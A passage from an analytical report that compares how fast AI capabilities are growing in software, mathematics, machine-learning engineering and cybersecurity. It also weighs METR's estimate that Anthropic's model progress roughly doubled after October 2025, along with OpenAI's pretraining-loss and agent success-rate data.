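The rates don't give a clear ranking. Only three rows have comparable units, with doubling times of 3.6 months for software, 4.7 months for cybersecurity and, if the speed-up factor is treated like a time horizon, about 2.7 months for Anthropic's training-code task. The last figure would put machine-learning engineering first, but it measures a program's speed rather than a task's length, and doubling one may not be as hard as doubling the other. Percentage scores are even harder to compare, because any test that starts near zero and ends near 100% will appear to have improved very quickly.

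The clearest result is that the pace of progress in software and mathematics changed at the same time, when the first reasoning models arrived. These are the only domains here with both a record from well before late 2024 and a visible change of pace. A self-improving loop should have changed the pace in software first, so training methods that suit both fields explain the timing more easily.

### One speed-up in software, or two

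Most of the fall in the doubling time for software skills, from seven months to 3.6, happened before 2026. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report in November equal about 110 days, which is longer than the January figure for models since 2024. METR changed its tasks in between, so this doesn't prove a slowdown, but it doesn't show a second speed-up either.

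METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This has little effect on the trend, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. Spread over two years, it would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 93.

Anthropic cites horizons of four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 about a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 about a year after that as evidence that progress is accelerating. But the horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year, doubling every 2.7 months, and eightfold in the second, doubling every four months. This may be partly because the first year covered the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for models. The figure for Sonnet 3.7 also varies between estimates. METR's January estimate was only 60 minutes, which would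 make the doubling times for the two years almost equal, at 3.1 and 3.3 months.

The best evidence for a possible second speed-up comes from the winter of 2025–26. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of just under five hours, and Opus 4.6 followed ten or eleven weeks later with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Taken at face value, these figures imply a doubling in less than three months.

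Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, while the old trend implied somewhat less than 20. The longest horizon had already reached half her median by February, and in March she called her forecasts for software much too conservative.

She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 5.3 hours, the model would hardly have improved on Opus 4.5, and the implied doubling time would be about 21 months. At 66 hours, the horizon would have doubled about every three weeks. These doubling times also leave out the uncertainty about Opus 4.5's own horizon.

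Measurements at the long end of the scale are also weak because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are double the true times, the horizons in that range are also doubled, an error equal to more than three months of progress. The choice of tasks also affects shorter horizons. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on the original collection and at 3 hours 34 minutes on the enlarged one in January, though the model hadn't changed.

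How much a model improves on older ones can depend on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the longest METR had measured, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Its 50% horizon was nearly eleven times its 80% horizon, compared with the usual four to six times.

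### How far the software horizon carries over

METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored, and its staff found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam tries to measure the difference by comparing horizons projected from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own staff's work. He finds that the projections at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did.

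A constant gap between benchmark and real-work horizons would not distort a comparison of growth rates, because a horizon that is always 33 times too long still doubles at the right rate. A growing gap would be more serious, because part of the benchmark's acceleration would not carry over to real work. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas performance on METR's tasks would suggest nearly certain success.

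But researchers probably give agents harder and vaguer work as the agents improve, which would lower the growth measured in this comparison even if the agents were improving steadily. Five months is also a short period for estimating a trend at 80% success. Naam's argument is therefore stronger on the level of capability than on its rate of growth.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about the models' level when it tested them on its own staff's tasks. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including two that top the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

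### Machine-learning engineering

Machine-learning engineering should accelerate first if AI is improving itself, but its record is short. On Anthropic's training-code task, the average speed-up rose step by step with each model from Claude Opus 4 to Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 16.5-fold, according to its system card, the report on testing and safety that Anthropic publishes with a model. These figures start only in May 2025, so they can't show whether the pace changed when reasoning models arrived. The comparison with people also stops at a fourfold speed-up, and nobody knows how long a person would need to reach 52-fold, or whether one could.

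The best-known public tests of AI research skills appeared too late to show what changed when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI released MLE-bench, a set of 75 past data-science competitions, in October 2024, a month after previewing its first reasoning model. METR's RE-Bench, which has seven research-engineering tasks, came a month later. PaperBench, in which models rebuild the experiments of published papers from scratch, followed in April 2025. At launch, the best agents earned a medal in about 17% of MLE-bench's competitions and averaged 21% on PaperBench, which are useful baselines for later progress. Scores on WeirdML, some of which predate reasoning models, jumped and then rose at much the same pace as before.

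METR also draws some of its time-horizon tasks from RE-Bench, so the software horizon already includes gains in machine-learning engineering, and the two can't count as separate evidence.

Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce papers' results, rose as quickly as any in the field. According to Anthropic, AI systems reproduced about 20% of the results in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is close to ordinary software work, because the code already exists and the right answer is known.

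Even the level of the leading models is hard to state, because their ranking changes with the time allowed. Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* (2026) describes a test of open-ended machine-learning research that rewards fast, sustained progress and checks whether the improvements generalise. GPT-6 Astra starts strongly and leads for most of the test, but Claude Fable overtakes it near the end, so a shorter test would have ranked Astra first.

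RE-Bench had found something similar when comparing models with people. With two hours for each task, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Whether AI was ahead of people at machine-learning engineering in 2024 therefore depended on the time allowed. A benchmark with a short time limit can make a domain appear to pull ahead when the models have only become faster at the early, easy part of the work.

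### Mathematics after the hardest test

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows the steepest long rise in the table. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the model then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

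The two scores are from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. The corrections can explain only a small part of the rise. If 42% of the original problems were impossible to get right, a score of 5% would correspond to between 8% and 9% on the remaining problems, which leaves almost 90 points of real improvement.

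Scores near the top of the range carry very little information. A score of 97.6% is about one problem short of perfect, since each of the 43 problems is worth 2.3 percentage points. Two models with the same score at this level could still differ a good deal in ability, and the test could not show any further speed-up in mathematics.

Mathematicians and AI companies have moved on to unsolved problems. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Google has also begun to produce proofs. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000. Machine checking leaves little room for a faulty step, but people still have to confirm that the formal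 statement matches the intended one.

If the result holds, AI has gone further beyond ordinary professional work in mathematics than in any domain of AI research. However, it is a single event that can't be placed on a scale, and there is no earlier series of comparable problems from which to calculate a rate. A list of solved problems also grows in jumps that depend partly on which problems people choose to try.

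### Science questions and abstract puzzles

Bengio and colleagues compared progress on several tests during 2025, which makes it possible to see how the order of the domains changes with the arithmetic. Besides counting points, one can count the share of errors that disappeared, or convert the scores to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the score as a fraction. This is the inverse of the S-shaped curve behind the ECI and the time horizon, so a step in log-odds corresponds to a step in ability if the test's slope is 1. It has the advantage of treating a rise from 5% to 10% as a larger achievement than a rise from 50% to 55%.

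| Test | Start | October 2025 | Points gained | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5% | 25% | 20 | 21% | 1.85 |
| FrontierMath | 10% | 25% | 15 | 17% | 1.10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75% | 85% | 10 | 40% | 0.64 |

Scores on GPQA Diamond rose least in points and in log-odds, but models eliminated the largest share of their errors on it. Science was the slowest or the fastest of the three, depending on the measure. Its rise in points was small partly because a model that starts at 85% cannot gain 20 points. Humanity's Last Exam had the largest gains in points and log-odds, but it is poor evidence about science in particular because it covers over 100 fields, including mathematics. None of these tests covers laboratory work.

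Solving the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 contributes nothing to building an AI system, so if a feedback loop were improving only AI research skills, scores on them should have lagged. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September.

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a harness (the software that connects a model to a test) that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory of earlier moves. The 37-point gap between harnesses is larger than Astra's 33-point lead over Opus 5 under the standard one, so better tools can look like several months of progress. Even under the standard harness, scores rose fast in a skill unrelated to AI research, though the test's publicity gave companies a good reason to train for it.

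### Coding against mathematics

Coding and mathematics are the most informative pair, since a computer can check both but AI laboratories need mainly one of them. Five reasonable comparisons give three different answers:

| Comparison | Coding | Mathematics | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of the change of pace | Late 2024 | Late 2024 | Neither |
| Time from near zero to saturation | 24 months on SWE-bench | 14 months on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics |
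| Gain in log-odds per month, 2025 | About 0.15 | About 0.12 | Coding, barely |
| Claude Fable 5.1 against its general index | 3 points above | Not given | Coding |
| GPT-6 Astra against its general index | 2 points below | 4 points above | Mathematics |

The dates are from Epoch AI's curve-fitting study.

Tier 4, the mathematics test, took ten months less to saturate than SWE-bench, the coding test, but the two started at different times. SWE-bench's two years include a period before reasoning models, when progress was slower, whereas Tier 4 launched after they arrived. A coding test of similar difficulty launched in July 2025 might have saturated just as quickly. Tier 4's problems may also be more uniform in difficulty. If all the problems on a test are about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them.

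The monthly gains take more work, because METR reports a time horizon and FrontierMath a percentage. METR's curve makes the log-odds of success on a task of length *t* equal to β(ln *h* − ln *t*), where *h* is the horizon. When the horizon grows from *h*₁ to *h*₂, the log-odds on any task rise by

β ln(*h*₂/*h*₁)

The gain in log-odds of success doesn't depend on the task's length. Between January and August 2025, the best time horizon in coding rose from about 40 minutes to 137. With a slope β of 0.86, that is a gain of 0.86 × ln(137/40), or about 1.06, over seven months. FrontierMath scores rose from 10% to 25%, a gain of 1.10 over nine months. Coding therefore improved slightly faster, at 0.15 a month against 0.12.

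A small change in the assumptions puts mathematics ahead. With a slope of 0.6, the coding figure falls to about 0.11. FrontierMath's slope is set to 1 here only for convenience, so a proper estimate could change the mathematics figure just as much. After 2025 the gap is larger but no easier to interpret. On Tier 4 the log-odds rose by about 6.6 in fourteen months, or 0.47 a month, which is three times the coding rate of 2025. But one more wrong answer at the end point would reduce the rise by about 0.7.

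Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. This is a strong reason to doubt the rows on speed, but it doesn't undermine the row on dates.

The two rows on individual models depend on who made the model, because Epoch AI's index compares models with one another, not fields with one another. Together, the comparisons don't support a lead for coding, but they are too imprecise to rule out a modest one. If coding improved 20% faster than mathematics from 2025 onwards, none of these measures would reliably detect it.

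### Cybersecurity as a separate case

Security results have improved at a similar pace to software results. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute first estimated a doubling time of eight months for the length of security task a model can complete, then revised it to 4.7 months. The newest models it had tested by May 2026 exceeded both trends. For METR's software tasks at 80% success, the institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, close enough to 4.7 that the difference may not be meaningful.

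The institute's estimate of the trend may have fallen from eight months to 4.7 months because models improved faster, or because the institute had more models and tasks to work with, so the two estimates don't show when the trend changed. The models that exceeded both trend lines are better evidence of a recent change. That evidence came at the same time as Mythos Preview's long time horizon on software tasks, so security may not be a domain separate from software.

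If gains spread from coding to security in the way the self-improvement view expects, security should improve at least one model generation after coding. But if both rely on the same skill, a single new model should be better at both at release.

The evidence mostly suggests that coding and cybersecurity draw on the same skill. Finding a weakness means reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it might fail, writing a short program to test the guess and trying again, which is also how a programmer tracks down a bug. Anthropic uses one automated reviewer to look for both ordinary defects and security flaws in its own code. Mythos Preview, which set the record on the training-code task, also found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software in the first weeks it was used to look for them. Anthropic's figures don't include a comparable count for earlier models, so they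 don't show how quickly this skill had improved.

Finding a flaw is also only one step in breaking into a system. An attacker may have to find a way in, obtain a password, move to another machine and keep access, and failure at any step can end the attempt. As with METR's longer projects, a small gain at each step therefore greatly raises the chance of finishing. Security scores could then seem to rise much faster than scores on a coding test made of single repairs, even when both depended on the same improvement.

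METR's collection could help to settle the question because it contains software, machine-learning and security tasks. Task length doesn't fully determine which tasks a model can do. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures were mostly security tasks, security would be a distinct skill with a shorter horizon. But METR's tracker pools the tasks into one curve, so the published horizon can't show whether the failures were concentrated in security.

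Splitting the collection by subject would introduce another bias. METR's software contractors had more experience than the people who did its machine-learning and security tasks. Less experienced people take longer, which makes a task look harder and a model that completes it look more capable. If security contractors needed 1.5 times as long as equally experienced specialists would, the security horizon would be overstated by the same factor. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that equals about two months of apparent progress, enough to hide a short lag behind coding.

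Companies could also have trained models directly on security. Many security exercises hide a short piece of text that a model can obtain only by breaking in, so a computer can check success instantly, just as it can check code with tests. A simultaneous speed-up in coding and security would then reflect training on both. Testing a model on security before and after extra training on ordinary programming tasks alone could distinguish this explanation from a shared skill. If security scores rose as much as programming scores, the skill would be largely the same, and the security record would be a second measurement of coding.

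## What sped up inside Anthropic and OpenAI after October 2025

Public benchmark records show one clear change of pace, in 2024. Most of the evidence for a second comes from inside Anthropic, where staff were using unreleased Claude models. METR could include those models in its analysis because Anthropic gave METR staff access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR examined whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI.

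### What METR saw

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on its assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and had benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and records of training compute, headcount, merged code and spending on AI agents. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they worked entirely from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic turned down a small number of their data requests.

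METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic redacted material including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other laboratories how to go faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

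Outsiders therefore have to judge METR as well as its evidence. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because, as thezvi notes, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team's reasons were that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last and that progress depends heavily on growth in compute.

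### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

METR estimates that scores on AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If so, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had in the previous two. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

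One of those assumptions is how the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks is spread. If a model solves every task that is easier than its ability, its score is simply the share of tasks below that level. The same rise in score can then mean a large or a small gain in ability, depending on how many very hard tasks the test contains. Two common assumptions give these gains, each in its own unit:

| Rise in score | Gain if difficulty follows a normal curve | Gain if it follows a logistic curve |
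| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% to 73% | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 95% to 98% | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Second gain as a share of the first | 67% | 95% |

The logistic curve has a longer tail of very hard tasks, so the last few points on a test count for more. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and many of its recent gains are in those last few points. An analyst who assumes a longer tail will therefore find more acceleration in the same scores.

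METR's estimate also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own scores show, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the first explanation is right, a true earlier rate about a third higher would be enough to lower the estimate to 1.4.

METR's wider judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team agreed, but not all. The judgement rests partly on the redacted evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether that evidence strengthened the benchmark-based estimate or left it unchanged.

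The claim covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can mark. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's caution that messier work may not have sped up as much. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well their models do their own staff's work, but Anthropic, as Naam complains, has not released equally detailed data, so there is no way yet to check whether the doubling carries over to its staff's work. METR also says it might be underestimating the speed-up, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and growth in AECI has at times understated the growth in practical effects.

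### One jump at Claude Mythos, or a lasting change

A single large jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress can produce the same gain over a year. Suppose an index stood at 150 in October 2025 and had been rising 10 points a year. It would reach 169 a year later if one exceptional model added 9 points on top of that trend, or if the index began rising 19 points a year.

| Invented index | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 | October 2027 |
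| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One jump in April 2026 | 150 | 164 | 169 | 179 |
| Lasting change of pace | 150 | 159.5 | 169 | 188 |

After twelve months the two rows are level, and a line drawn from the first point to the last would give 1.9 times the old rate in both. They differ only in the slope after the jump. Anthropic's public models look something like the first row, with Claude Mythos Preview as the jump, so the models released since then matter a great deal.

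METR added three unreleased Anthropic models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR placed each on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. Including the newest models raised the estimate from Anthropic's published 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

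Three models in about four months are a short record. In the invented example, the index gains 2.5 points from July to October if there was one jump and about 4.8 if the pace changed. That difference is a little over 2 points, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for one leading model's score extends about 3 points each way. Anthropic's scores are probably more precise because it can run every benchmark on every model, but the difference would still be hard to see in three models. Another six months of releases would make it much clearer.

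### What METR thinks caused it

METR used nonpublic figures to rule out faster growth in training compute, but rough arithmetic makes the conclusion believable. If each tripling of compute adds 7 points, gaining 9 extra points a year would require training compute to grow about twentyfold a year instead of the usual fivefold. Growth that large would be hard to miss in the records METR examined.

Other possible causes are that Anthropic hired more researchers, used more compute for experiments, bought better training tasks or found better methods without much help from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI help they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

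METR roughly estimates AI's contribution at 80% for October 2026. If that is a share of the extra pace, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level, and everything else alone to about 1.2 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. So far, AI has contributed almost entirely by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

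The self-reported gains that accompany these figures are much larger. In informal Slack polls in October, where staff voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR reasonably treated these polls as very weak evidence. Its May review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026) had found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had framed them poorly. An individual's speed is also a poor guide to the company's, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait weeks for chips.

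### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's published figures have risen during 2026. Some measure how much AI speeds up research, and others measure how fast the models are improving, whatever the cause.

| Date | Where Anthropic gave it | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Statement on Claude Mythos Preview | AI speeds up research by well under 2 times |
| August 2026 | Public risk report | Significantly faster because of AI, but not yet 2 times |
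| August 2026 | Private version of the same report | Just under 2 times, and more likely too high than too low |
| September 2026 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Autumn 2026 | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |

The two August rows differ mainly in tone. Anthropic said publicly that the factor was below two, but wrote privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

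In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), staff agree with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra of METR went further in a personal comment, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

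Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index depends on how a model judges who led a piece of work. The rise is easy to overinterpret. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data to Claude leading most internal research by mid-2027. Using only the February and August figures, a straight line would reach 50% in February 2027 and an S-shaped curve would reach it in October 2026.

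McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stands relative to its safety policy. The company has since listed its shares, and thezvi points out that securities law restricts what it can publish until 14 December.

### Whether AI use rose before the speed-up

If AI help caused the second speed-up, it should have grown before the speed-up, with at least enough time in between to turn research into a finished model. Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, eight months before METR's dividing line. That is early enough, but AI helped only a little at first, and most of the rise in merged code came after 2025.

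Kwa's formulas for research output roughly estimate how much the extra code could have contributed. The last column assumes that software research supplies half of all progress, as in the earlier invented index.

| Period | Code merged a day | Speed-up of software research | Speed-up of overall progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.29 times | 1.14 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 1.62 times | 1.31 times |
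| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 1.77 times | 1.39 times |

The AI help available at the end of 2025 could therefore have raised the pace of progress by about a seventh. The models of that time drew on research done months earlier, when AI helped even less, so AI can't have started a near-doubling in October 2025. This agrees with METR's view that other causes were important at first. Anthropic also attributed the jump at Mythos Preview to human efforts, without giving details. The index of work that Claude leads was still below 1% in February 2026, so any AI contribution until then was assistance.

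By October 2026, AI could explain more of the speed-up. The newest models could have benefited from AI's help in the second quarter, which would account for about 0.39 of the extra 0.9, or 43%. For AI to account for 80%, as METR estimates, software research would have to run about 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI. The difference may be because AI helped in ways that a count of code misses, such as reading results and planning runs, or because its help grew a good deal over the summer. METR's 80% may also be too high. If the whole speed-up was 1.4, METR's lower estimate, AI help at the second quarter's level would explain nearly all of it, and the two sets of figures would be consistent.

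AI help thus grew alongside the speed-up and kept growing after it began. This is what we would expect if AI help sustained a speed-up that something else had started. But we would see the same pattern if AI help did not cause the progress, and people used AI assistants more because better models had made them more useful.

### OpenAI's index

OpenAI's progress has hardly sped up, even though the company uses AI in its research about as heavily as Anthropic does and would be expected to show a similar change. OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for reasoning models since September 2024. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's released models gained 16 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 15 points a year.

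Part of the difference between the companies comes from the baselines. Epoch AI's 14 points cover only reasoning models, while METR's baseline for Anthropic also includes months before the faster growth that Epoch AI found in reasoning models. Starting both baselines in late 2024 would probably lower Anthropic's figure, though nobody outside the company can calculate by how much.

OpenAI may also have sped up less than Anthropic. Anthropic might have got more help from AI, or it might have been behind its rivals in 2024 and caught up. If it was catching up, Anthropic would have sped up while the frontier of the whole field moved no faster than before. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers lies between the two companies' figures.

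### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has also published a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies report their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of *N* tokens it is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ)

where *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.819 means that the model gives the right next token a probability of about 44% on average (a geometric mean, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. The difference looks small, but it accumulates. Over a paragraph of 100 tokens, the second model gives the actual wording a probability about 365 times higher.

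Pretraining loss is evidence about whether AI research capabilities are improving ahead of other domains, because pretraining text can be on any subject. Benchmark scores at OpenAI and Anthropic also reflect reinforcement learning on tasks that the companies choose and a computer can check. Pretraining happens before this reinforcement learning, so if only reinforcement learning on code had improved, coding scores would rise without changing the loss. A falling loss suggests that the underlying model is getting better at many things at once, including those that nobody trained it on specifically.

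Published figures show that OpenAI's progress in lowering pretraining loss paused for a long time and then resumed. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining losses despite being released almost three years apart, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses to each other. Loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, released in early 2026. GPT-6.2 has a much lower loss than GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's next internal model has a lower loss still.

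The pause fits the training-method explanation of the 2024 speed-up well. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must have come from post-training. The gain from post-training was large, since GPT-5.5 Pro scores 24 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4.5. Pretraining loss does not measure this gain.

The recovery may have come from better pretraining methods that OpenAI's researchers found with AI help, or from a return to larger training runs after a period of easy gains from reinforcement learning. A larger run lowers the loss as reliably as a better method does, and METR excluded compute only for Anthropic. The pace of OpenAI's index did not visibly change during the recovery, so gains from pretraining may have replaced post-training gains that had become harder to find.

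The loss curve may be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would distort the curve if it isn't corrected for. OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out text is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Losses from different companies are comparable only if they are measured on the same text with the same tokens. Microsoft did this for its MAI-2 Base model, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819, about the same as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has not published a comparable figure.

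OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began once it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks "such a sudden transformation is plausible in deep learning research too". If he is right, research-level mathematics changed before AI research did, at the company where one would expect the feedback to be strongest. But thezvi objects that everything improves over time, so the timing doesn't show that the lower loss caused the mathematical results. Pachocki doesn't claim to know which abilities will appear at lower losses.

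### No breakdown by domain

METR had Anthropic's training compute by domain and its scores on individual benchmarks, but the public version gives no separate growth rates for coding, mathematics, science or anything else. It also gives none for the stages of training, which would have helped to separate a general improvement from one in reinforcement learning. A combined index can't replace them, because very different changes give the same total. In this invented index, coding has 40% of the weight and mathematics 30%:

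| Points gained a year | Before | Every domain speeds up | Only checkable work | Only coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 10 | 19 | 22.9 | 32.5 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 19 | 22.9 | 10 |
| Everything else | 10 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Combined index | 10 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Epoch AI's domain indices allow a partial check of the last column because they compare one company's models with everyone else's. If only coding had sped up at Anthropic, and other companies had continued at much the same pace, Claude's software index would have risen more than 13 points above its general index within a year. Claude Fable 5.1, released eleven months after October 2025, has a software index 3 points above its general index, and some of that lead dates from earlier generations. The narrowing gap between Claude's mathematics and general indices also suggests that the speedup was not limited to coding.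 That gap would have widened if coding had sped up without mathematics.

The check can't distinguish between the other two columns. If only checkable work had sped up, the software index would be about 4 points ahead of the general index. That is 1 point more than Claude's actual lead, and the uncertainty of a single model's score is much larger than 1 point. The check also covers only released models, so it misses Models 2, 3 and 4, which led METR to revise its estimate from a possible jump to a probable change of pace.

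## Which parts of AI research the systems do well

OpenAI has published a record of what its researchers ask their agents to do and how often the agents succeed, which is more informative than a combined index. The agents do noticeably better at some parts of the work than at others, which suggests that research-relevant capabilities don't form a single domain.

### Success by kind of work at OpenAI

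OpenAI reported in November that its agents independently complete an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Individual rates vary widely around these averages. The table adds two rates from a Russian news article on the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and three for broader categories of work from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

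| Kind of work | Scope | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | Specific task | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Specific task | 72% |
| Communication | Broad category | 69% |
| Analysis | Broad category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Broad category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | Specific task | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | Specific task | 29% |
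| Writing code that runs finished models for users | Specific task | 25% |

The two lowest rates are for building software, even though models score close to or above skilled people on software benchmarks. Code that serves a model to users has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on many chips, and benchmark tasks seldom require either. Agents are also more than twice as good at monitoring a training run as at starting one, though both are part of the same project.

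The ranking doesn't follow ease of checking either. Automatic tests can check serving code fairly well but can't check status reports, yet agents do far better at communication. This counts against a simple version of the view that training methods set the order. But the rate for communication could be too high, because a reader may accept a plausible but flawed summary, whereas faulty code is more likely to fail when it runs. If most monitoring tasks are short, that may also partly explain their high rate.

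### How OpenAI estimated success

OpenAI described its method in September, when it published figures for January to July. It used an AI agent to classify each task as a success or a failure and to estimate how long it would have taken a person. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine, and dropped any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. By November it had updated the method.

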